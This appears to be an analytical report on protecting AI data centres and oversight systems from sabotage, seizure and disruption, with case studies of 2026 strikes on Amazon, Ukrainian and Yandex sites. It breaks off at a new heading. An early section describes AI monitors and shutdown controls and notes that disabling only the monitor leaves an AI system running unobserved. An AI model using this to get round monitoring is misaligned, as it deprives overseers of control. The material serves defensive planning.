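# How states and AI developers protect compute and oversight infrastructure from being disabled

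## What can be disabled, and what hedging means

Compute means the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, together with the power, cooling and networks that keep the chips working. Much of it is in very large data centres at fixed addresses. Oversight infrastructure is smaller, and consists of the logs, monitors, inspections and shutdown controls that let a developer or government follow what AI systems do and stop them. A hostile state, a host government or a disloyal employee can disable either. Owners and governments protect them with measures ranging from blast walls to threats of retaliation, and must pay for most of these long before they know whether an attack will come.

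### The parts of an AI data centre

An AI data centre consists of chips, power, cooling, a network and staff. Builders pack the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), tightly into racks about the size of a wardrobe so that the chips can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI.

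Electricity reaches the racks from the public grid through a substation, from gas turbines on the site, or both. Batteries and diesel generators provide limited backup if the main supply fails. A gigawatt of diesel generators can reach the yearly emissions threshold for a major US permit within a few hours of running, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its site estimates notes that the largest sites increasingly install backup well below their peak load.

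Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outside the building. Fans cannot take over if this fails, because the racks exceed the practical limit of air cooling, which *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts a rack. The network joins the racks into one machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training cluster of that size that spans several neighbouring buildings on a single network. Data centres also depend on skilled staff. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), a poll by the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, found that more than half of operators had trouble finding qualified people.

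A failure in one system can disable the next. If the grid drops and the generators do not start, the coolant pumps stop, and racks at this density overheat quickly. *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) reports that even a short break in cooling can force GPUs to slow down or shut off. Chips that have power and cooling but no network cannot share a job. In the Uptime survey, power accounted for 56% of operators' impactful outages, far more than any other cause. Most sites in that survey are conventional, and Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) concede in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that nobody yet understands well how often or why large AI sites fail. They also describe a worldwide shortage of generators, transformers and switchgear, so an attacker who wrecks a transformer could idle thousands of undamaged chips until a replacement arrives.

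### A few very large sites

The clearest public figures for single sites come from Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*. The two researchers, at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, started from Epoch AI's data on 11 American and Chinese sites and added their own estimates of water and floor space. The table compares their figures for five of the sites with those that Epoch AI published at the end of November 2026. Both count chips in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match the site's performance, because some sites use other chips. Project Rainier, for instance, runs on Amazon's own.

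| Site | Chips, earlier in 2026 (H100 equivalents) | Power, earlier in 2026 (MW) | Cooling water (litres an hour) | Chips, November 2026 (H100 equivalents) | Computing power, November 2026 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 472,000 | 751 | 458,000 | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 476,000 | 614 | 375,000 | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater, Georgia (Microsoft) | 437,000 | 506 | 309,000 | 769,000 | 636 |
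| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 255,000 | 295 | 180,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 281,000 | 279 | 170,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |

The two power columns measure slightly different things. Epoch AI puts Abilene at about 147 megawatts a building with cooling included, so the earlier figure of 295 megawatts looks like two whole buildings, whereas the November column covers only computing equipment. If so, the real growth is larger than the table suggests. The water column is even less certain, because Clancy and Naugle estimated it by multiplying power by an average of 0.61 litres per kilowatt-hour. Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, which evaporate little water, so its figure is probably much too high. An attack on the water supply would therefore hurt Abilene far less than a site with evaporative cooling towers.

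The five sites in the table hold about 28% of the computing power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI estimates that its tracked sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30% to 79%. If power is a fair stand-in for compute, five sites in the United States hold about an eighth of the world total, and perhaps as little as a twelfth or as much as a fifth. The money is similarly concentrated. Clancy and Naugle list Rainier at $24 billion and roughly calculate, from standard rack layouts, that its halls would fit into about five hectares. Capacity at 93 large AI sites followed by the International Energy Agency rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

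Owners cannot hide large data centres, because the chillers, rows of generators and substations show up in commercial satellite images. Epoch AI's researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched the images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched Amazon's in Indiana. Some of Amazon's standard halls are harder to interpret because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside, but Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks grow denser. A defender should assume that a rival state knows where the large sites are.

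### Training and everyday use

The damage from an attack depends on what the chips were doing at the time. Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Clancy and Naugle found a median training time of 1,572 hours, or about nine weeks, in a sample of only 13 notable 2025 models whose training time was public. Inference is the everyday use of existing weights to answer people's requests.

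A single failed GPU normally halts an entire training run, because the chips split the work and must exchange results before starting the next step. Engineers guard against this with checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights and the rest of the computation's state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends saving one every five to ten minutes. After a fault, the whole cluster restarts from the last snapshot. Meta lost only 3 to 5% of its training time to this at 32,000 GPUs. At 100,000, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which would leave as little as 44% of the time for useful training. They instead divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each working on its own share of the data, so that only the group with the fault has to restart. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut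 the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%.

That remedy was built for scattered breakdowns, such as the bad memory, failed drives and software bugs that Meta recorded. Because each group sits inside one building, the method might in principle keep a training run going if one building is lost. But the buildings are near each other, and a strike on a substation they share would stop every group at once. A checkpoint would then help only if a copy is stored elsewhere and a comparable cluster is free to load it.

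Failures in everyday use are smaller, and recovery is faster. A copy of a model that only generates text has no work in progress worth saving, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* allows less than a minute to load the weights and restart a failed copy. The replacement can also be far from the customer. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes some 10 seconds to write a long answer. A distant site can therefore take over if it has the weights and spare chips, but without spare chips customers notice the failure within moments.

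Donnellan and colleagues say that data centres serving customers clearly need high resilience, but that the industry still disagrees about how much is needed at training sites, some of which were built quickly using designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining. More recent projects tend to be sturdier. A serious power or cooling failure at a training site can waste a great deal of work without any customer noticing. Clancy and Naugle cite industry estimates that training recently took nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity and that everyday use will overtake it within five to ten years. If so, disabling a data centre will increasingly mean cutting off a service that people are using.

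### Oversight infrastructure

Oversight infrastructure comprises the systems that a developer, government or treaty partner uses to monitor AI activity and, if necessary, stop it. A developer might run a program that reads each action its AI agents take and halts the job if an agent exceeds its permissions. A government might require exported chips to report their location, so that officials learn when a shipment has ended up in the wrong country. Under a future agreement to limit training, a treaty partner might count a rival's cooling units from orbit and send inspectors to check the count. Satellite counting already works to some extent. Epoch AI infers a site's computing power from the type, number and size of its cooling units, and judges that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

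The loss of a data centre draws attention at once, but the loss of a monitor may leave the AI system running with nobody watching it. An attacker who wants the system to keep working unobserved therefore has reason to disable only the monitor.

### Sabotage, seizure and disruption

Disabling compute or oversight infrastructure means making it unusable to its owner. Sabotage damages equipment, software or data, for example with a missile or a few altered lines of code. Seizure transfers control, as when troops occupy a site or a government takes over the chips by decree, and the machines may keep running for someone else. Disruption cuts off something the site relies on, such as grid power, a fibre cable, spare parts or a software licence, without taking control of the site or necessarily damaging anything inside it.

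Rival states can attempt all of these. Clancy and Naugle list chips, electricity, water, training data and skilled workers as targets. They separate direct attacks, such as Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, from indirect ones through hacking, economic pressure, diplomacy or propaganda. Many communities already resent data centres and the power and water projects that come with them, and a foreign government could use propaganda to feed that resentment and delay construction. Hacking appeals to attackers because intrusions into cooling and power controls leave less evidence of who acted, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

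A host state is best placed to seize a site, because the site is already on its territory and subject to its police and courts. Clancy and Naugle compare a country that relies on foreign compute to an air force that flies from another country's airfield and can lose the use of it overnight. Suppliers can refuse to ship parts, withhold updates, or sell equipment that has been tampered with. Insiders already have access. About 3,000 people were working on the Abilene site in July 2025, and Epoch AI says builders of such sites struggle to vet workers from so many firms.

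Accidents do not count as disabling, but most of the evidence about how data centres stop and restart comes from them. Losing a transformer cuts power to the same racks whether it burns out by accident or a saboteur blows it up. However, accidents seldom knock out the main supply and the backup together, which a competent attacker would try to do.

### Hedges

A hedge is a measure paid for in advance that limits the loss if infrastructure is disabled. Examples include a spare transformer in a warehouse and a copy of the model weights in another country. Both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Hedges fall into six types.

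| Family | What it buys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resist damage | A site that is harder to break | Anti-drone screens, reinforced or buried halls |
| Absorb loss | Work that continues after a part or a site is gone | Spare capacity elsewhere, stored checkpoints |
| Keep intruders out | Fewer openings for hackers and insiders | Staff vetting, isolated cooling controls |
| Avoid dependence | Freedom from a foreign party's power to cut supplies or switch equipment off | Home-made chips, on-site power |
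| Preserve monitoring | Oversight that survives an attack | A second monitor on a separate power supply |
| Deter | An attacker who decides against trying | Threats of retaliation |

Deterrence fits the definition loosely, since a threat of retaliation makes an attack less likely but doesn't help a site that has already been hit. Different kinds of hedge can also work against each other. For example, a copy of the weights abroad makes losing the original site less damaging, but it gives thieves another place to steal from.

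It is unclear which hedges work against the attacks that states and individuals actually carry out, and whether hedges make an attack more likely. In Clancy and Naugle's analysis, two rival states each build up their own AI resources and can degrade the other's, so one side's growth gives the other a motive to strike. The analysis is a causal diagram without numbers, so it can show that such a spiral is possible but not how probable it is. Supporters of the 2025 thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) hold that rival states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them, and that this shared vulnerability can keep the peace. If they are right, a data centre that nobody can disable weakens the deterrent, and a rival may prefer to attack before the data centre is fully protected.

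## What happened when data centres were attacked in 2026

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026. Most of the sites belonged to cloud or internet providers, which provide banks, shops and public bodies with storage, computing power and network connections. Only two, both in Russia, are publicly reported to have housed supercomputers for training AI models. The attacks are therefore better evidence of how buildings, power and cooling fail when a site is hit than of the effects of losing a very large AI site.

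### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February. Iran retaliated the same day with drones and missiles against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March drones directly hit two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a strike near an AWS facility damaged it, according to a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

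The blasts caused only part of the damage. Amazon reported structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from putting out the fires, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). The authorities had also cut the electricity, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Fire crews generally want the power off before they spray water near electrical equipment, but that stops every server on the circuit, so a drone can shut down far more equipment than it hits.

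AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones (AZs), each consisting of one or more data centres, so that a customer with copies in two zones can carry on if one fails. The Gulf attacks affected all three zones in the UAE. The March strike in Bahrain damaged one zone, and Amazon began advising customers to move to other regions. Most had moved by April, when a second zone failed and the whole Bahrain region became unavailable. Amazon said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

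The cause of the April failure is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months after the first attack, and that Iranian state media claimed the site had been "destroyed". Reuters mentions only a disruption in April, so the missile strike and the April disruption may be separate events.

On 15 September, 198 days after the first hits on its sites, Amazon told customers which losses were permanent. In the UAE, it could not restore anything that customers had kept only in one particular zone, and it was still working on the other two. In Bahrain, it had run out of ways to recover anything customers had not moved out before the region went down. It promised updates on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027, but set no date for reopening either region. The Journal described the damaged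 sites as still mostly offline at that point.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran later threatened American technology firms by name, as well as Stargate UAE, OpenAI's part of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Emirati leaders unveiled the campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025. It is to draw 5 gigawatts, and OpenAI planned to use about a fifth of that. The Journal estimates that chips and buildings cost $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so OpenAI's share alone would put at least $50 billion of infrastructure within 200 miles of Iran. The campus would also be far larger than the Amazon facilities, which would make it easier to hit.

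OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September, people familiar with the matter told the Journal, and the deal appears to have stalled. OpenAI did not comment. It is hard to say how much the threats contributed, because Iran had by then fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE and investors already knew that it could hit a data centre there. Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, told the Journal that the war had upset much of the reasoning behind the Gulf's offer of capital, cheap energy and easy construction. An attacker can evidently delay AI capacity before it is built. The Emirati government is now revising its plans, and its options include dispersed and underground buildings.

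### Data centres in Kyiv

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications sites on 23 September. A strike that day cut fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. She counts at least six damaged data centres, including those of the operators MiroHost, Parkovy, Data Group, Utels and Pautina, and adds that Russia also hit infrastructure of the telecoms companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reports attacks on data centres of at least eight companies, some of which Russia hit more than once. The counts may differ because only one includes the telecoms companies. Russia's defence ministry said the sites processed intelligence for the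 Ukrainian armed forces.

Little is public about what failed inside these data centres. Some suspended operations, and the households were offline only briefly, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*, which draws on Reuters. The article doesn't give the length of either disruption. Operators who expect to be hit again have good reason not to tell Russia which strikes worked, so their silence doesn't imply that the damage was light. The household outage is also weak evidence about the data centres, because Russia was striking the internet companies' own networks at the same time.

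### Yandex, Sberbank and VK

Ukraine struck back two weeks later, and President Volodymyr Zelensky described the strikes as a response in kind. The main target was Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which develops the YandexGPT language models and runs a search engine, a cloud platform, and taxi and payment services.

On the night of 7–8 October, drones started a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Yandex Cloud began having problems at 1:31 a.m., and engineers had not stabilised it 40 minutes later, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Yandex at first reported only a power supply incident, but the whole site then stopped. The data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry, and Ukraine may have been aiming at either. Two more strikes on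 Yandex within days make the data centre the more likely target.

Yandex's main consumer services kept running during the outage, and the company told cloud customers to move their work out of the Sasovo zone. But according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*, the outage also restricted the creation of new virtual machines and databases on the platform, which must have made that advice harder to follow. Websites that depended on Yandex, including those of the national railways and the property platform Cian, had problems the same day.

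On 9 October drones knocked out several sections of the data centre in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow, a newer site that Yandex had designed for 63 megawatts. On the night of 10–11 October drones hit the site at Vladimir, east of Moscow, and it stopped completely. Satellite images from before and after that attack show hits on five of the nine buildings and both server areas out of action, according to *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*, a Czech report on volny.centrum.cz that cites Radio Free Europe.

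The Vladimir attack disrupted services well beyond Yandex's cloud customers. More than 80 of the cloud platform's services had problems, including the interface through which other companies use YandexGPT, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). Antoniuk reports that people had trouble with taxis, food orders, e-mail and payments, and that the Alice voice assistant and smart-home devices stopped working in some households. Yandex advised cloud customers to stop relying only on switching between its zones and to find other recovery plans.

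A person familiar with Yandex's systems had told The Bell, a Russian business outlet, to expect this pattern, saying that the company can absorb the loss of one data centre, but that losing two creates serious problems and losing three could endanger core services. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reports the remark. It also puts the Kaluga strike before the one on Sasovo, which conflicts with Yandex's announcements and most other reports.

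Sources disagree about how many data centres Yandex has. The Free Press Journal and UA.News count five, and UA.News names the two that were not hit, at Mytishchi and Ivanteevka near Moscow. Antoniuk counts six, as does the Russian news agency RBC, cited by UA.News in *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*. The sixth could be a second site near Vladimir that Yandex planned to open in 2026, according to Puzyrevskiy, its cloud division's chief technology officer, in *Infrastructure updates*. Five is the safer count of established sites. On either count, Ukraine hit at least half of them within four days.

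It is also unclear how many megawatts were lost. The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, and *Атаки дронов на дата-центры России усугубили дефицит мощностей* (2026), which summarises reporting by the business daily Kommersant, counts all of it as lost. That is probably an overestimate, because Kaluga lost only some of its modules. The market was already short of an estimated 150 to 200 megawatts before the strikes.

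Drones then struck other companies' sites. On 14 October they hit a Sberbank site at Balakovo on the Volga, and on the night of 18 October a VK site in the Leningrad region. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main domestic rival in AI, and VK owns the social network VKontakte. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) gives both dates. The extent of the damage at Balakovo is not public, and VK says its services were unaffected. Sberbank's two best-known supercomputers are at Skolkovo, near Moscow, far from Balakovo.

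### Lost service

Loss of service is the best-documented harm because customers noticed it immediately and both Amazon and Yandex reported it. In the Gulf, banking apps, corporate services and financial platforms failed along with Amazon's sites. Most of Amazon's customers there are running again from other regions. The UAE normally has strict rules on where domestic companies keep their data, but it let some of them move it abroad.

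Yandex had its key cloud services working again by 23 October, 15 days after the first strike. Vedomosti reports that it opened a new cloud zone in 13 days. The company still claimed force majeure, a release from contractual duties because of events outside its control, for the 42 days from 8 October to 18 November, according to a letter to customers quoted in Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). Its service guarantees applied in full again from 19 November. Since Yandex would then be in breach if the platform failed, it had little reason to announce a recovery too early.

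These dates apply to services, which Yandex could run from other premises. On 9 October the company said it was very difficult to give a timetable for restoring equipment in the damaged buildings. Kommersant gathered estimates of two to six months to replace power and cooling equipment, and about a year and a half to build a new data centre. Amazon's sites in the Gulf were still mostly offline after six months, which matches or exceeds the upper end of the replacement estimate.

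Yandex also had to withdraw its revenue and profit forecasts for 2026, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры* (2026). In the same results, Yandex said that access to all services was back, but that its engineers had yet to restore every feature. The results cover the months before the attacks, so they do not include October's costs.

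### Lost data

Amazon and Yandex have both admitted permanently losing customers' data. These admissions are embarrassing and could lead to compensation claims, so there is little reason to doubt that the losses happened. How much data they lost is less certain, because only the companies can measure it.

Amazon has not published a total. Yandex reported on 10 November that it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It said the remaining 2.84% could not be recovered because the equipment was critically damaged and its platform held no backup copy. A company whose only database was in that 2.84% lost all of it. Vedomosti reports that users of Yandex Disk, the company's file-storage service for the public, had regained access to 99.99% of their files by the start of December.

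These figures also changed over time, and the early ones overstated the losses. In October, nobody outside the company could tell whether a file had burned or was on an intact server without power. Neither Antoniuk nor Meduza reports lost data at the Ukrainian sites.

### Lost AI research capacity

It is much harder to establish how far the strikes set back AI research. Yandex trained its models on three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov at Sasovo and Galushkin at Vladimir. All three use Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. According to Yandex, as cited in the Czech report, more than 500 employees ran over 200,000 jobs a month on them. All three stopped when their sites stopped operating.

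*Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (UA.News, 2026) summarises an investigation by T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, which concluded that the data centres hit by drones would be out of use for a long time. According to the investigation, much of the damage came from soot and other products of the fires, which entered the server racks through the cooling system and caused widespread short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, and replacing ruined A100s would take years because American export controls bar their sale to Russia.

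Yandex's *energy efficiency* page describes "direct free cooling", in which the data centres draw in outside air all year and pass it through the server rooms. The method needs no conventional air conditioning. Puzyrevskiy reports a power usage effectiveness of 1.1 at one Yandex site, which means cooling and other overheads add only about a tenth to the electricity the computers use. The drawback is that if a roof or a neighbouring building burns while the fans are running, they pull smoke towards the servers. Soot can conduct electricity, and it can corrode circuit boards long after the fire is out.

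It is unclear whether this happened at Sasovo or Vladimir. Filters may have caught some of the soot, and if the site lost power, its fans would have stopped, so less smoke would have come in after the first minutes. In a strike on a liquid-cooled AI site, overheating would probably be a greater danger than soot, because sites with sealed coolant loops draw in much less outside air.

On 26 October, in its first comment on the supercomputers since the attacks, Yandex said that none of them had been damaged, that it had already moved all three, and that they would soon be working at new sites, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы*. The company gave no date for restarting them, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026).

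The two accounts are closer than they look. T-invariant's findings reached the press before Yandex had commented, and UA.News reports them as settled fact. Jauns.lv's *Ukrainas dronu triecienos cietušo "Yandex" superdatoru atjaunošana varētu prasīt vairākus gadus*, a Latvian report based on the independent Russian channel TV Rain, gives very similar estimates but makes them conditional, with restoration taking at least half a year if soot got in and one to three years if fire or blast reached the machines. The specialists based those estimates on the design of the sites and the shortage of parts, and nothing in either report suggests that anyone had inspected the hardware.

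Yandex has customers and shareholders to reassure, and no outsider has checked its claim that the supercomputers were undamaged. On the evening of 8 October it could not confirm that the damaged equipment at Sasovo was recoverable. It concedes critical damage to equipment that held cloud customers' data, so the attacks did destroy some servers. Moving three machines in about two weeks would be odd if fire had gutted them, but not if they were intact or needed cleaning. The attacks probably did not destroy the supercomputers, but may have contaminated or partly damaged them. If the machines come back into service within a few months, most of T-invariant's forecast will have been wrong.

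The documented loss is therefore downtime of at least 18 days for Chervonenkis and Lyapunov and at least 15 for Galushkin, counting up to Yandex's statement. At 200,000 jobs a month, that is roughly 100,000 jobs delayed, moved elsewhere or dropped. Other losses are likely, but nobody has measured them. Valery Stromov, who runs Yandex's Alice and smart-device business, told Forbes in September that the company automatically lends servers to model training at night, when fewer people are sending requests. If so, every ordinary server that burned also reduced training capacity. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimated for Radio Free Europe that the company had lost half or more of its computing power, but he no longer works at the company.

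A source told Kommersant that the three machines provide 73% of Russia's supercomputing power, with Sberbank accounting for another 23%. By that measure, Ukraine stopped most of the country's capacity in four days. But the machines are tiny compared with the largest AI sites. Galushkin has 1,088 A100 chips, and scaling by the speeds that CNews lists makes all three machines equivalent to about 3,400 A100s. Epoch AI put the Stargate site at Abilene at the equivalent of about a million H100s in November, roughly 300 times as many, and the H100 is a considerably faster chip. Yandex could move its supercomputers elsewhere, but an owner could hardly do that with several hundred megawatts of liquid-cooled racks.

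### Sites and recovery times

| Site | Date in 2026 | What failed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE | 1 March | Structure, power, then water damage; all three zones affected, one beyond recovery | Not recovered after 198 days; no reopening date |
| Amazon, Bahrain | March and April | One zone damaged in March; whole region unavailable after a second zone failed in April | Not recovered by 15 September; next update due early 2027 |
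| Kyiv, at least eight companies | From 23 September | Some data centres suspended work; about 100,000 households lost internet | Households: brief, exact time unknown. Data centres: unknown |
| Yandex, Sasovo | Night of 7–8 October | Fire; whole site and its cloud zone stopped | Site: unknown |
| Yandex, Kaluga | 9 October | Several modules | Site: unknown |
| Yandex, Vladimir | Night of 10–11 October | Whole site; hits on five of nine buildings | Site: unknown |
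| Yandex Cloud as a service | From 8 October | More than 80 services had problems | Key services 15 days; normal contract terms 42 days |
| Yandex's three supercomputers | From 8 and 11 October | Stopped with their sites; damage disputed | At least 15 to 18 days; restart date unknown |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | 14 October | Unknown | Unknown |
| VK, Leningrad region | Night of 18 October | No services, according to VK; damage to the site unknown | Unknown |

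## Hardened buildings, underground sites and air defence

Most data centres were designed to keep out intruders and to keep running when equipment fails. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Scientific American that industry standards deal mainly with access to the building (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In Russia, protection against air attack was not a standard part of data-centre projects until recently, according to a market source in Kommersant's *Стойки за ценой не постоят*. Owners now have to add it to buildings that are already running, with options ranging from steel mesh to excavation.

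### Screens and nets

Generators, chillers and transformers usually stand outdoors because they need air or are too bulky to house. Dmitry Dorofeev, who runs a Russian company that makes physical barriers, lists rooftop chillers, substations and server halls as the most attractive targets, according to CNews' *Гигантский российский страховщик потребовал от ЦОД устойчивости к атакам БПЛА*. The October strike on VK's site damaged transformer equipment and a warehouse, the regional governor said in Kommersant's *Цели обработки данных*.

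An anti-drone screen is a mesh of steel cable on a rigid frame, set some distance from the equipment. When a drone hits the mesh, it gives way, slowing the drone considerably and setting off the warhead in the air. Blast pressure falls quickly with distance, so a few metres can save a chiller. Some fragments will still get through, and a second drone may pass through the hole the first one made. In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft conceded that defences of this kind could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026).

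Russian specialists told CNews that anti-drone netting costs from tens to several hundred million roubles a site (80 million roubles was about $1 million in October). Most of the money goes on posts, fixings and labour, and little on the mesh. Nets do not interfere with radio signals or aircraft, so owners can put them up under ordinary building rules. Russia has had a design code for anti-drone structures since December 2024.

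### Camouflage

Russia's Digital Development Ministry advises operators to make existing sites less visible from the air. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute told Stokel-Walker that hanging nets and screens can hamper aerial reconnaissance. Russia has also tried smoke at other kinds of facilities.

Concealment works best against a drone whose pilot or camera picks the final aiming point. It does nothing against a drone that flies to stored coordinates, and the locations of large sites are well known. Paint and netting also cannot hide several hundred megawatts of waste heat from an infrared camera. Camouflage may still make it harder for an attacker to tell which of nine similar buildings holds the supercomputer.

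### Blast protection

The most detailed public specification comes from VSK, a large Russian insurer that was looking for a data centre in July 2026. CNews obtained the tender, which called for a building that could take a direct hit from a drone weighing up to 350 kilograms, flying at up to 350 kilometres an hour and carrying the equivalent of 80 kilograms of TNT. The drone must not pierce the structure, bring down load-bearing parts or break the seal of the rooms that house servers, batteries and generators. Ventilation and exhaust shafts must bend so that neither a drone nor its fragments can fly straight in.

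VSK's document lists what a worried buyer asks for, but it is not evidence that any builder has met the standard. It also covers only 50 racks, which at the required minimum of 8 kilowatts each would draw about as much power as three of Nvidia's AI racks.

American sites have had some blast protection for years, including reinforced windows, doors that resist forced entry and vehicle barriers. Their owners were guarding against car bombs and smuggled explosives, and missiles were "not the top priority", according to a security consultant quoted in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). These measures protect the ground floor, but drones usually come in from above.

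A building that meets VSK's standard can still be disabled. Cruise missiles commonly carry several times as much explosive as the standard specifies. A bent shaft stops fragments but lets smoke through, and walls do not prevent an outage when the fire brigade cuts the power. Oleksandr Olshansky, president of MiroHost, lost his Kyiv data centre to a Russian strike in September. He told Stokel-Walker that no fire-suppression system is designed for a direct hit by a bomb, missile or drone.

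### Detection and jamming

Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn of an approaching drone, but only shortly before it arrives. A drone at VSK's maximum speed covers ten kilometres in under two minutes. That is enough time for staff to take shelter and perhaps save some work, but not for the police to arrive.

A jammer drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. Dorofeev points out that jamming fails against drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to their pilot and against autonomous ones that steer by machine vision. A site that relies on radio sensors alone can also miss drones that transmit nothing.

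The law restricts jamming much more than it restricts nets. In the United States, aviation and communications laws generally forbid private companies to interfere with drones, even over sites they protect, according to CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*. Congress extended some counter-drone powers to state and local police in December 2025. The federal rule implementing this change took effect in July 2026 and has two tiers, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). Officers who pass an online course may detect and track drones and warn their operators. Only officers who train in person at an FBI centre in Huntsville, Alabama, may disable or seize a drone, even in an emergency. Police also need a licence from the communications regulator for any equipment that transmits.

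Few officers hold the higher certificate. Staff from only 46 agencies had received the training by July, according to Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber's members want more protection, and Crenshaw and Roberti ask the government to open more training sites. In December the Justice Department clarified which detection tools police can use without breaking surveillance laws, but the approved ways of stopping a drone remain limited, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*.

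Senator Tom Cotton's April 2026 bill would let trained private security staff disrupt, seize or destroy drones that pose a credible threat. It would also authorise $250 million over five years for equipment. It covers nuclear plants, key substations and grid control centres by name, but a data centre would qualify only if the Department of Homeland Security designated it as high risk.

### Air defence

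Guns, missiles, lasers and interceptor drones can stop aircraft that jamming cannot, but some still get through. Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings in the UAE despite the country's strong air defences. Falling wreckage from a successful interception can also cause damage.

Governments provide almost all air defence, so data centres compete for it with cities, airports and refineries. Jesse Marks, an analyst whom Jones cites, argued in March that data centres are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. He thought the important question was whether those states had given data centres the same protection or treated them as ordinary commercial property. The UAE is now considering underground buildings for its AI sites.

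In Russia, experts and companies complain that it is unclear where site owners' duties end and the Defence Ministry's begin, according to Kommersant's *На объектах критической инфраструктуры может быть введено временное госуправление*. Owners can buy anti-drone nets but cannot order an air-defence battery, so the division of duties determines who is to blame when a drone gets through.

The United States has so far concentrated on procedure. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reports that in November five federal departments agreed on a common process for evaluating counter-drone equipment and deploying it without endangering aircraft. The government has also finished a safety assessment of a military laser, which the War Department wants for the southern border and for bases. Martin told Stokel-Walker that the United States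 and China have more room to build far from likely conflict zones, an advantage that money cannot buy in the Gulf.

### Russia's rules

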